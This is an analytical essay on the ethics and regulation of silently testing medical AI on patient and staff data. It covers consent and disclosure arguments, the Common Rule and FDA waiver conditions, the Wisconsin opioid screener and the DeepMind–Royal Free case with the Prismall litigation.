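Another argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI diagnosis. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm hold that patients have this right because they are entitled to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Hatherley objects that patients have rational concerns about many things in medicine, including how insurers manage care, and cannot refuse them all. Hospitals would also have to maintain a second diagnostic service without AI, at great expense.

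The objection about cost is much weaker in a silent trial, because the model plays no part in patients' care and the hospital would not need a second service for those who refuse. A patient who worries about monopoly has good reason not to help train the monopolist's model, and the hospital could respect her wish by leaving her records out. It would still have to keep track of refusals and accept some selection bias, and Hatherley's worry about the breadth of the right remains. Even so, a right to refuse is more practical here than in the cases Ploug and Holm had in mind.

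According to the materiality argument, AI use is relevant to a patient's decision about treatment because many patients might choose differently if they knew. Hatherley replies that preferences alone cannot create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would not have to disclose his sexuality. Hatherley also follows the legal scholar Glenn Cohen in comparing AI advice to other influences that doctors never mention, such as half-remembered lectures and the outcomes of their last 30 patients. *Data over dialogue* (2025) defends an ethical duty to disclose and finds the case for several narrow legal duties stronger than Cohen does.

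Cohen's comparison does not fit a silent model, because a lecture influences the doctor, whereas a silent model only takes information from the doctor and the patient. The model's presence is irrelevant to whether the patient should have the operation, but it may matter a good deal to whether she wants to contribute to the model, a decision Hatherley had no reason to consider in the article.

The last argument is that AI can undermine shared decisions between doctor and patient. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for instance, favoured treatments that extend life over those that improve its quality. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a clinician who knows the values built into a tool can still discuss the options properly. Neither the argument nor the reply applies to a silent model, because it plays no part in these discussions.

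Hatherley also fears that a hospital that has told patients about a poor tool may feel it has done its duty and use the disclosure to avoid blame. Similarly, a hospital running a silent trial could put up a poster and then treat it as permission to share records carelessly. This risk is a good reason not to let a notice replace data security, but it does little to justify having no notice.

Hatherley's conclusion applies only to locked tools, so it does not cover a system that learns from the people it observes, as the Toronto kidney model did when the researchers retrained it. A developer therefore cannot cite the article to defend training on patients in secret.

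### Consent to a tool that does not work

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, share Hatherley's fear that disclosure will be used to excuse bad tools, but they do not reject disclosure itself. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. They argue that it cannot justify using a tool that the doctor has good reason to think faulty. A patient cannot judge the tool's accuracy or repair it, and her consent does not make it safer. The health system must first show that the tool is safe, effective and fair.

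Evidence of that kind is scarce. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

A silent model may also be faulty, and nobody knows at the start whether it is. But no one relies on it, and the trial can provide some of the missing evidence. Spector-Bagdady and London's central objection is therefore no reason to stop a silent trial, and it supports running one before anyone asks patients to accept the tool. The objection does apply to the trial's own defects, because a notice or consent form cannot fix an insecure log or a study with too few patients to answer its question.

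They also separate choices that belong to the patient from features of the hospital that affect everyone. A patient can decide whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking therapy. She usually can't opt out of an automatic sepsis warning built into the hospital's records, any more than she can choose how the hospital sterilises its operating rooms. For such features, they want rigorous standards to protect patients where consent cannot.

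Like the sepsis warning, a silent model runs in the background for everyone. Unlike the warning, it doesn't protect the patient, so she loses no protection by refusing, and leaving out her record doesn't disrupt the ward. The legal scholar Peter Schuck holds that the right to autonomy is stronger the less a choice affects other people. By that standard, a patient has a fairly strong claim to stay out of a training set, where one missing record rarely matters, but a weaker claim to stay out of a small test, where a few refusals matter more.

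Spector-Bagdady and London's criticism of "front-door consent" applies directly to silent trials. Patients often receive a thick packet of forms on arrival and must sign or go elsewhere. They rarely read or understand it, and the two critics describe such consent as coerced and often unwitting. A sentence about silent AI deep in the packet would let a hospital say it had told everyone, though hardly any patient would know. Spector-Bagdady earlier suggested, with Rahimzadeh and colleagues, that researchers encourage openness across the whole hospital. This is more promising if the notice appears where people will see it.

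### What consent forms in AI trials contain

Even when researchers ask for consent, their forms often leave out basic details about the AI. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026), Hui Li, a physician in Changsha, China, and colleagues examined the consent forms of 114 AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry that publishes such documents. They found that 66 forms (58%) did not disclose the type of AI or its intended use. Only 34 of the trials lacked a description of the AI method in their public registry entries. For some trials, then, anyone reading the registry entry could learn more about the AI than participants could from the consent form.

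Twenty-one forms (18%) mentioned no risks. Only 26 listed privacy or confidentiality, the main risk in a silent trial. The researchers also checked whether people could read each form in about ten minutes and with no more than early college-level reading skills. Only 16 forms (14%) passed both tests, and the forms for riskier trials were no easier to read.

Some of these trials may have told patients more about the AI than the forms on the registry suggest, since staff may have explained it aloud and the final forms may differ. The study did not test what participants understood. The sample also leaves out trials without a public consent form, including any silent trial run entirely under a waiver. The figures therefore cannot establish how many silent trials tell their patients, but they do show that a signed form is poor evidence that a patient knew about the AI.

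Every form promised a right to withdraw, but 51 (45%) did not explain what would then happen to the person's data. Thirty promised to destroy it, 29 allowed researchers to keep using what they had collected, and four let the participant choose.

The forms were no clearer about future research. Thirty-one allowed it without further consent, 23 required new consent, eight ruled it out and 52 gave no information. Li and colleagues propose a checklist under which every form would describe future uses and let patients choose what happens to their data if they withdraw. Those two items would matter more than most of the forms' current contents to patients in a silent trial, whose treatment stays the same whatever they sign.

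## Research rules on observing people without their knowledge

In the mid- to late 1960s, the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men have sex with one another in the public toilets of an American city without telling them he was doing research. His 1970 book about them, *Tearoom Trade* ("tearoom" was slang for such a toilet), is still a standard example in debates about covert observation.

Humphreys, then a graduate student, posed as a voyeur. According to Inside Higher Ed, the men accepted him as their "watchqueen", the lookout who signalled if the police were coming. He took notes on their behaviour and wrote down their licence plates. In this account, a police contact then gave him the men's home addresses, but LibreTexts' *An Ethical Controversy*, part of an online textbook, says he used public databases. He visited men at home, disguised so that they would not recognise him, and collected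 personal details under cover of a survey.

Critics objected to Humphreys' methods rather than his subject. The men in the toilet knew that someone was watching, though they were mistaken about why. None of them had agreed to let him trace their addresses, and he hid his identity and purpose when he interviewed them at home. His list of names could also have gotten men arrested or fired.

Humphreys defended the ethics of his study early on and was stunned by the backlash, according to Sociology Lens' *Laud Humphreys' Tearoom Trade*. One practical defence is that an open study might have been impossible, because the men would not identify themselves or give interviews on the spot. The political scientists Yanow and Schwartz-Shea argue that the study satisfied the principle of beneficence, that research should do good, and that most critics ignored this. They also object that the case for regulating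 non-experimental social science rests on repeated citations of three notorious studies, including this one, rather than on any systematic assessment.

Beneficence is a reason to value Humphreys's findings, but it does not explain why the men should have had no say. This defence is strongest for his notes on behaviour in the toilets, which he could have kept without recording anything that identified the men. His record of their licence plates is harder to defend. A visit code in a triage log is much like a licence plate, because it identifies a patient only when someone with access to a second database looks it up.

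### Who counts as a research subject

The Common Rule is the main set of American regulations on research with people. The government issued it in 1991 and revised it in 2017. The current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so it may not cover a company that tests an AI system with its own money.

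The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which includes testing and evaluation. A living person becomes a human subject in either of two ways:

- A researcher obtains information through an intervention or interaction with the person, and uses it.
- A researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about the person.

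The word "generates" matters for AI. When a model infers from a patient's notes that she probably misuses opioids, it creates private information that the notes may not contain.

Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It is also private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. The men in the toilets knew about the lookout but had no reason to expect a written record, and the licence plates made that record identifiable.

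### Research that needs no consent

Some research on people is exempt from most of the Common Rule, including its consent requirements. One exemption covers the observation of public behaviour, even with video or sound recording. The research must meet at least one of three conditions:

- The researcher records nothing that would readily identify anyone.
- Disclosure outside the research would not expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
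- The recordings do identify people, but an ethics committee has carried out a limited review of the protections for privacy and confidentiality.

Research rules might permit a camera that counts visitors in a hospital lobby without their knowledge. The case for a microphone at the triage desk would be much weaker, because patients describe their symptoms there and do not expect anyone else to be listening.

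Another exemption covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for a different purpose. It applies if the researcher records the information without identifiers and does not contact the people or try to re-identify them. It can also apply to identifiable health information when the research use already falls under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. HIPAA has its own permission rules, so a study exempt from the Common Rule may still need a patient's authorisation or a separate waiver.

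The exemption matters for silent observation because its text does not require the records to exist before the study begins. A triage nurse enters a patient's pulse to treat the patient, so a model that reads the entry seconds later is arguably making secondary use of it. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady also point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that trials of AI systems sometimes use only de-identified data, which takes them outside committee review.

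### The five conditions for a waiver

If research is not exempt, an ethics committee can still waive consent under section 46.116(f) of the rule. It must find and document that the research meets five conditions:

1. The risk to the people studied is no more than minimal.
2. The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use a version without identities.
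4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give people further relevant information afterwards.

The text leaves much to judgement. In 2008 a federal advisory committee told the secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that ethics committees should measure minimal risk against the daily life of an average person. Otherwise a researcher could impose greater risks on people whose lives are already dangerous.

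The advisers distinguished between research that is impracticable and consent that is merely hard to obtain. A waiver may be justified if asking for consent would leave too few records, skew the sample, or change people's behaviour so much that the results would be meaningless. It may also be justified if contacting people would threaten their privacy. Convenience, cost and speed do not justify a waiver on their own.

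The advisers also suggested considering whether the people concerned would object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. This takes their likely wishes into account without requiring anyone to ask them.

Humphreys's study shows why research has to meet all the conditions. He could have argued that an open approach would drive the men away. But exposure could have ruined them, so the study would have failed the minimal-risk condition however useful its findings were.

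Information given afterwards is usually called debriefing. The advisers were thinking mainly of studies in which researchers hide something at the start to avoid influencing people. They thought debriefing would not usually apply to research on existing records. A patient whose records pass through a silent model might therefore never be told about it, even though the committee had followed the rule.

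A patient's refusal binds the committee in one situation, when a hospital has asked for her "broad consent" to store identifiable information and use it in future research. If she says no, the committee cannot later waive her consent for that storage or use. This protects patients who refuse, but it also gives hospitals a reason not to ask, since a refusal rules out a waiver.

Committees also have options between full consent and none. They can shorten the information that researchers must give, or let people agree without signing a form. In the triage department, a clerk might explain the model in two sentences and record a spoken answer, though this would still be difficult with the sickest patients.

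The rule is looser for research on public benefit programmes that state or local officials run or approve. The committee must find only that the research concerns such a programme and could not practicably proceed without a waiver. It need not find that the risk is minimal. A silent test like the one on homelessness described earlier might qualify, even though people seeking housing have a great deal to lose.

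### The FDA's rule for minimal-risk studies

Until recently, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had much narrower exceptions to informed consent for the research it regulates, covering certain life-threatening situations, emergency research and some military operations. In 2017 the agency said it would not object to waivers in minimal-risk studies, and FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) added these waivers to its regulations from 22 January 2024. The five conditions for a waiver match those of the Common Rule.

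The FDA's authority depends on the product being tested, not on who pays for the research. A company that privately funds a clinical investigation of a medical device must therefore follow the agency's consent rules. This requirement partly fills the gap in ethics review that Levi and colleagues criticised.

Some medical software does not count as a device. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics committees, lists the criteria that decision-support software must meet to be excluded. Among other things, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations. In the United States, the Toronto kidney model would not have been excluded, because it analysed images. It is less clear whether a triage model that uses typed notes and numbers would be.

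Some commenters on the FDA's proposal argued that waivers conflict with ethical codes, including the Declaration of Helsinki. The agency replied that the rule upholds the principles behind those codes, because it limits waivers to low-risk research that could not practicably proceed otherwise. Another commenter cited a paper which concluded that many people would not want researchers to enrol them without asking. The FDA agreed that committees may consider whether people would object, but decided it would be too burdensome to make researchers show that most would agree.

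That answer is reasonable for tens of thousands of emergency patients, whose reasons for taking part or refusing may vary widely, but it is less convincing for a few dozen nurses, because a hospital could ask them for their views in an afternoon.

### Canada and the professional codes

Audrey Ferron Parayre summarised Canada's national research policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2), at the Toronto workshop. Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, compared the policy's 2018 edition with 13 other guidelines on research outside emergency care. All 14 limit waivers of consent to minimal-risk research that would not be feasible or practicable without them.

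A criterion in the Canadian policy is whether researchers could answer their question properly, given the study's design, if they had to get consent beforehand. Like the American rules, the policy provides for telling people afterwards where practicable. They may then be able to withdraw their data, though this achieves little if a model has already trained on it.

Other guidelines differ in ways that would matter to the triage nurses. A British draft from 2014 allows the usual consent process to be waived if it would impose "a disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources", which is more lenient than the American advisers' interpretation. According to Siriwardana and colleagues, only one of the 14 guidelines includes the condition that people must not lose financial benefits when their data is used commercially. That condition would be relevant to nurses whose decisions are used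 to train a product for sale.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code comes closest to describing AI observation of workplaces. It allows psychologists to study job or organisational effectiveness without consent if they protect confidentiality and the study poses no risk to anyone's employability. It sets similar limits for naturalistic observation and archival research. A triage log that managers could search by nurse would not meet these conditions. However, the code binds psychologists, not software engineers, and it also permits research without consent where laws or institutional rules allow it.

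The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, is worded more strictly. The 2024 version requires free and informed consent for collecting and storing identifiable or re-identifiable data, and for foreseeable later uses. Where consent is impossible or impracticable, an ethics committee may approve secondary research on stored data. The declaration has no general waiver for minimal-risk studies. A silent trial on a live feed does not clearly fit this exception, though a hospital could argue that an entry becomes stored data as soon as the nurse saves it.

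### The quality-improvement route

A hospital may not need a waiver if it can classify silent observation as quality improvement. According to HHS guidance, most quality improvement work is not research under the Common Rule. For work that is not research, the regulations require no ethics review and no consent from patients or staff, though other laws may still apply. The guidance is not binding and predates the revised rule, but HHS says it still reflects the department's general thinking.

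According to the federal description quoted by the University of Illinois's research protection office (OPRS), the research rule does not cover activities limited to "implementing a practice to improve the quality of patient care" and collecting patient or provider data about how that goes, for clinical, practical or administrative purposes. In one federal example, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and checks whether errors fall.

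A silent model does not fit this description well, because the hospital has not yet put anything into practice and is running the trial to find out whether the model works there. The department warns that a project may be research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention and collects outcomes to establish how well it works. A silent model does not fit that description either, because it does not intervene in anyone's care. This leaves hospitals room to choose the classification, as Singapore General Hospital did when it treated its chatbot study as quality assessment.

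The most useful way to decide whether a project is research is probably to ask who will use the results. The MRCT Center advises that local improvement work is not typically research, but may become research if the aim is to apply its lessons more broadly. A hospital that evaluates a tool it has bought to decide whether to switch it on can reasonably call the evaluation quality improvement. A vendor that uses the log from that evaluation to build a model for hundreds of hospitals has a much weaker case for calling its work quality improvement.

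According to HHS, a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. A company therefore cannot avoid the research rules merely by keeping its results secret. Publishing an account of a project does not make it research either, because, according to HHS, people publish accounts of non-research projects for many reasons.

OPRS requires ethics review when an investigator expands a local improvement project into research on people. By then, a silent system may have recorded months of work that nobody agreed to contribute. The ethics committee can still refuse the new use, but it can no longer let people decide beforehand whether to be recorded.

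### The Wisconsin opioid screener

The University of Wisconsin's hospital silently tested a model that screens clinical notes for signs of opioid misuse, described in *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023). Software turns the notes from a patient's first 24 hours into standard medical codes, which the model uses to estimate the probability of misuse. In the finished system, if the estimate is high, an alert recommending an addiction consultation appears when a clinician opens the patient's chart.

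Before switching on the alerts, the team tested the model on 100 adult hospital encounters from 2021, chosen to include extra patients with diagnosis codes for substance use. A physician and an informatics expert reviewed the records. The model had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92%, but the sample was so small that the true sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from 66% to 99%. That range would fit a sample in which the model caught 13 of 14 patients.

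The hospital described the project as quality improvement but still submitted it to its ethics committee, which found it exempt as secondary research on existing health records. Afshar and colleagues add that the study met the requirements for a waiver of consent. An exempt study does not need a waiver under the Common Rule, and they do not explain whether this was a precaution or satisfied another requirement.

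Staff heard about the tool through presentations and a weekly electronic newsletter, and interviews with five clinicians led to changes in the alert. The article mentions no notice to patients and no opt-out.

The secondary-use exemption was easier to apply here than in many silent trials, because the 100 encounters were already in the records. But the information was very sensitive, and a false label of opioid misuse could harm a patient if it reached an employer or led a doctor to dismiss the patient's pain. The hospital evidently took security seriously, since approvals for moving health information between the Microsoft and Epic cloud systems caused the project's longest delay.

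The plan also called for running the model on two years of earlier inpatient records as a comparison group. With 10,000 earlier patients and an expected misuse rate of 3%, the model would label roughly 300 people. This is a reasonable way to test whether automatic screening helps, and asking every former patient for consent could introduce bias or cause distress. Even so, a former patient might be surprised to learn that a computer had searched her old notes for signs of addiction.

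### Are the triage nurses research subjects?

Suppose a vendor supplies the hypothetical emergency department with a triage model and trains it on the nurses' decisions, intending to sell it to other hospitals. A federal grant pays for the work, so the Common Rule can apply. Because the vendor is systematically trying to learn how triage works across hospitals, the project looks much more like research than a local check of a finished tool does, even if the vendor calls it product development.

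The patients are human subjects if the vendor can readily identify them. Removing their names may not change this if the vendor's engineers can look up the visit codes in the hospital's records. If the engineers receive only data they cannot readily trace to anyone, the patients are not human subjects under the rule, even though data about their illnesses is still used to train the model.

It is less clear whether the nurses are subjects. The definition does not exclude employees, and HHS's reference to "provider or patient informed consent" suggests that staff can be subjects. But the information must be about the nurse for her to qualify, and a hospital could argue that a triage level is only about the patient because it describes the patient's urgency. That argument is reasonable if the analyst only compares the level with the patient's outcome, but weaker if the vendor collects the nurse's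 decisions to reproduce her judgement.

If the system never interacts with a nurse, the information it collects must also be private for the rules to apply. She knows that the hospital keeps her chart entries, so she can hardly claim to expect no record of them. But she may not expect software to store the words she deletes or the time she hesitates before choosing a level. The New York study described earlier is simpler because its software put a question to the nurses for research purposes, which could count as an interaction or intervention.

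If a staff handbook warns that the hospital may record everything on its computers, a nurse has less reason to expect privacy. Under this part of the definition, that warning could weaken her claim to be a research subject, and with it her claim to be asked for consent.

Removing a nurse's login from each row of data may not make her anonymous. If the row shows the time and only one nurse was at the desk then, anyone with the rota can identify her. The vendor could give engineers only the date, or group the times into longer periods. If nobody working on the research can readily identify her, she no longer counts as a human subject under the second test, which covers identifiable private information.

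The exemption for health information covers patients more clearly than nurses, because a nurse's triage decisions are not information about her own health. A study is exempt only if all its involvement of human subjects fits the exempt categories. Including nurses could therefore make the whole study subject to the rule, unless the researchers remove the nurses' identities from the data or another exemption covers them.

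### Impracticable or merely inconvenient

If the study is not exempt, the ethics committee has to consider waiving consent. For patients, the argument that consent is impracticable is fairly strong. Some arrive unconscious or too ill to discuss research, and excluding them would remove many of the cases in which triage matters most. Asking them later might still miss those who died or could not be reached. If the hospital argued only that asking would slow down the desk, it would be relying on speed and cost, which the advisory committee considered insufficient.

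Nurses are much easier to ask for consent, because the hospital knows who they are, sees them regularly and could explain the model at a staff meeting. Under the Common Rule, the hospital must ask in a way that minimises coercion and undue influence, so the request should not come from the manager who decides the nurses' shifts. An independent researcher could collect the answers without telling the hospital who refused.

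Refusals could still damage the study. If the least confident nurses declined, the model would learn only from the more confident ones. The FDA accepts that research may be impracticable without a waiver if researchers could not get enough consenting subjects to carry out the study as designed, even when some people could easily give consent. But it does not accept a researcher's resistance to asking for consent as a valid reason. The hospital would need evidence that refusals were likely to spoil the results.

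Researchers could also change the study's design. A test that compares the model with patients' outcomes does not need the nurses' decisions. If the vendor wants to train on those decisions, it probably doesn't need to know who made them. A committee should consider such alternatives before accepting that consent is impracticable, because researchers could otherwise make it impracticable themselves by choosing a design that needs everyone's data.

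The rule does not require the committee to treat patients and nurses alike. It could waive consent for patients, require a notice in the waiting room and still make the researchers get the nurses' consent. The patients' waiver would depend mainly on good data security. The nurses would also need protection from their employer, since a log that managers could use to discipline them would be hard to describe as minimal risk.

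### Whether fear of reactivity can justify secrecy

Nurses who know about the model might triage more cautiously, especially if they think someone will compare their decisions with the model's. The American rules allow researchers to take this into account. HHS's advisers gave an example of a study in which explaining the purpose would bias people so much that the results would not be meaningful. The FDA also accepts that researchers in some studies may withhold full information at first because people would otherwise act differently.

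But researchers would need to show that a change was likely to be large enough to spoil the study, not merely possible, and the size of such effects varies. They would also still have to meet the conditions on minimal risk, rights and welfare. If the hospital is worried that nurses would refuse, that suggests they would object to the waiver, which counts against granting one.

The argument is also stronger for testing than for training. If nurses are more cautious than usual during a test, the model could look better or worse than it would on an ordinary shift. For training, the vendor presumably wants examples of good triage, and extra care may not make the nurses' decisions any less useful as examples.

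Even a real risk of reactivity rarely requires complete secrecy. The hospital could tell nurses that it will test a model sometime during the year, without giving the dates or the exact comparison. The German researchers did something similar when they warned pharmacies about test calls months in advance. Nurses could refuse beforehand, and the hospital could explain after the test what it had recorded.

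If the hospital also wants to train the model on the recordings, it should give the nurses that explanation, let them object, and delete the objectors' rows before giving the log to the engineers.

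## DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital: testing on live patient records

In October 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to Google's AI company DeepMind. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in kidney function.

Streams used no AI and learned nothing from the records. It applied a fixed NHS rule to changes in a patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to clear it. The case matters for silent trials because the trust used live records to test a tool before anyone relied on it for treatment. British regulators, lawyers and judges then disagreed about whether patients had implicitly consented to that testing.

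### What the trust sent

The High Court judge Heather Williams gives the fullest account of the facts in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023). The trust already had a secure data feed to University College London for an earlier kidney project. When that project ended, the trust redirected the feed to DeepMind, considering this more efficient than closing the feed and setting up another. The trust also sent up to four years of past records in one batch.

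From then on, DeepMind received a message whenever one of the hospitals admitted, moved or discharged a patient, ordered a test or reported certain results. A message could include the patient's name, address and date of birth, and sometimes a clinician's typed notes. Nobody told the patients, asked for their consent or gave them a chance to opt out, as both sides in the later lawsuit agreed.

Most of the testing did not need real records. DeepMind designed the app with invented data, ran it on thousands of fictitious patients, and then worked with hospital staff to test it on a live feed of made-up records. The hospital's clinicians tested it on real patients only in the last phase, at various times between December 2015 and December 2016. They compared the kidney injuries found in ordinary practice with those the unreleased app found.

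Cían Hughes, a doctor central to developing Streams, estimated that this comparison involved 200 to 300 patients of the kidney team. He said that the other records were in the app's database throughout, but that nobody opened them through Streams during the tests.

The trust's agreement with Google covered a kidney alert and also real-time "detection, diagnosis and decision support" for a range of illnesses. In November 2015 an NHS research ethics committee approved a DeepMind study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury. According to the companies, that approval was for a wider project they never pursued, and they used the trust's records only for Streams. If so, the committee's approval was not the basis for testing Streams on real patients.

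### Does implied consent cover a test?

That basis was implied consent. When a patient has a blood test at a hospital, the NHS assumes she agrees to the laboratory showing her results to a nurse, because sharing them is part of treating her, which it calls direct care. In 2009 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, advised them to seek consent before disclosing identifiable information for most other purposes, with an exception for local clinical audit, in which a hospital checks the quality of its own care. The trust therefore needed the test of Streams to count as direct care, even though staff were not yet using the app to treat anyone.

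Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, wrote to the medicines regulator in October 2016 that implied consent was not an appropriate legal basis for sharing patient records because clinicians had not yet used the app to provide direct care. She also thought the trust had made too little effort to inform patients or let them object. That December she told the trust that implied consent applies only if the sharing matches people's reasonable expectations. In a further letter, quoted in National Health Executive's *Patient data shared with Google on 'inappropriate legal basis', says NDG* (2017), she wrote that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the aim is to treat patients with it later.

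Under her approach, telling patients can affect whether the sharing is lawful, because people can hardly expect something they have never heard of. In a later letter, the National Data Guardian (2018) recommended that the more unexpected or controversial a use of data is, the more effort organisations should make to bring it within patients' expectations. But a poster alone could not have solved the trust's problem, because even if it had led patients to expect a test, it would not have made the test part of their treatment.

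The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who enforced data protection law, reached a similar conclusion in July 2017. ICO's press release *Royal Free* (2017) announced that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Denham found that patients would not reasonably have expected their information to be used this way, and that the trust "could and should have been far more transparent". In an example reported by Digital Health, she said that a patient arriving at an emergency department would not expect an outside company to have access to their data to test a new app. She also considered the number of records excessive.

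Her office asked the trust to sign an undertaking to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials;
- explain how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients in future trials that used personal data;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to ensure transparency;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with her office.

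Denham did not fine the trust. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), doubted that she could have, because a fine required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A hospital could therefore break the law by testing software on patients' records without telling the patients, and still avoid a fine if the records stayed secure.

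### The trust's defence

The trust argued that it had used the records to make sure Streams was safe. Royal Free's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app* points out that Caldicott herself accepted the importance of careful safety testing before anyone relies on a new tool. According to Hughes, the final tests did reveal problems with the hospital's data, and DeepMind then created new fictitious patients to reproduce and fix those problems. As with the file formats in Toronto, live data exposed faults that the earlier tests had missed.

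This is a good reason to test on real records, but it doesn't explain why the trust told nobody or sent so many records. The kidney team was already treating the patients in the comparison and could have told them about it. Streams needed earlier blood results to detect a change in creatinine, which justifies keeping some history. But in 2016–17 the trust asked DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, which suggests the app could work without much of the original batch.

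The trust was also unclear about what it was testing. In October 2016 Caldicott understood from the trust that the tests focused on "refining the design and functionality" of the app. The Royal Free later wrote to her that it had used patient information only to test the app in a live environment before full deployment, and apologised if it had not made this clear. Hughes likewise told the court that the design work was finished before the tests on real patients began. The difference matters because checking that a finished tool works in a particular hospital is closer to patient care than developing a product is.

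DeepMind's main defence was that it had acted only on the trust's instructions. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dominic King, its clinical lead, noted that Denham's office accepted this and had raised no concerns about data security. But they also admitted that the company had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians and not as something accountable to patients. "We got that wrong," they wrote, and they called it a mistake not to have publicised the work in 2015. The company went on to publish its contracts with other NHS trusts.

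### The lawyers' audit

The trust commissioned the audit from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in May 2018 that testing Streams had not breached the duty of confidence. Caldicott's 2018 letter sets out the firm's reasoning and her objections. Linklaters considered the test part of care because its sole purpose was to prepare Streams for eventual use with patients. The firm also argued that a disclosure is acceptable if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

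Caldicott objected that this test was framed from the clinician's point of view instead of the patient's. It also relied heavily on a court case about anonymised data, decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. She acknowledged that only the courts could rule on the law, but her objection is persuasive. Clinicians who run a trial usually believe in it, so a test based on their consciences would rarely stop one. Her own standard is harder to apply because a hospital has to find out what patients expect, but it can at least ask them.

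Linklaters also argued that there is no breach of confidence unless someone suffers a detriment. This resembles the argument, discussed earlier, that an unseen prediction cannot wrong a patient because it does not harm her. Caldicott replied to Linklaters that interfering with a reasonable expectation of privacy is enough for a breach.

Denham asked for Caldicott's opinion in a 2018 letter, *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London NHS Hospital*, and wrote that she knew of no guidance on how to introduce technology like Streams without breaching confidence. By July 2019 the trust had completed the actions Denham required, and she closed the case.

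### Why the class claim failed

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He claimed damages for misuse of private information. English procedure allows one person to represent others only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides agreed that this meant every member of the group needed a realistic prospect of winning, so the claim had to be judged on the weakest individual case.

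Williams therefore imagined a person who had visited a hospital once, for nothing sensitive, had perhaps left before seeing a clinician, and had already posted about the visit on social media. The person's record contained a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the medical complaint, and DeepMind stored it securely for up to a year without anyone looking at it. Williams concluded that such a person had no realistic prospect of success, and in May 2023 she struck out the claim for everyone.

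Few of the patients can have been much like this imaginary one. Linklaters had found an average of more than 100 messages per patient, and people with long-term kidney disease probably had far more detailed records. But Prismall could not rely on those stronger cases without showing that members of the group had different interests.

Williams also considered whether the test was direct care, and partly disagreed with Caldicott. She held that the comparison on 200 to 300 patients was clearly direct care, because the app was already developed, the patients were under the kidney team's care, and their clinicians were looking at the same information through the hospital's usual systems. She thought Caldicott had relied on a blanket rule that nothing in testing can be care. But she accepted that Prismall had a realistic prospect of showing that the bulk transfer was not direct care, because it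 took place about 16 months before the app went into use and may have served wider purposes.

The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024. In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) agreed that patients normally, but not always, have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes. Google had pointed to two patients, including Prismall, who had spoken to newspapers about their treatment. The judges called this argument "not an attractive one", since Google had used large quantities of patient data for its own commercial purposes without the patients' knowledge. They still accepted that some members of the group might have no claim.

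The ruling did not settle whether the trust should have told its patients. Sharp and colleagues stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if people brought them in time. The judges also left the exact limits of direct care undecided, so they neither endorsed nor rejected Williams's view of the side-by-side test. Misuse of private information requires a fairly serious intrusion, but a hospital can fail in its duty to inform patients without causing one, so Denham's finding on transparency still stands.

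### A silent trial inside the hospital

UK guidance still leaves room for argument about tests like this one. The General Medical Council's 2017 guidance on confidentiality allows doctors to rely on implied consent for direct care. The Caldicott principles, which date from a 1997 report and cover the handling of identifiable records, now include a duty to tell patients how their confidential information is used. In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, published in August 2019, Caldicott, who wanted patients to face "no surprises", wrote that she was helping the Health Research Authority clarify its guidance on using patient data to develop healthcare technologies.

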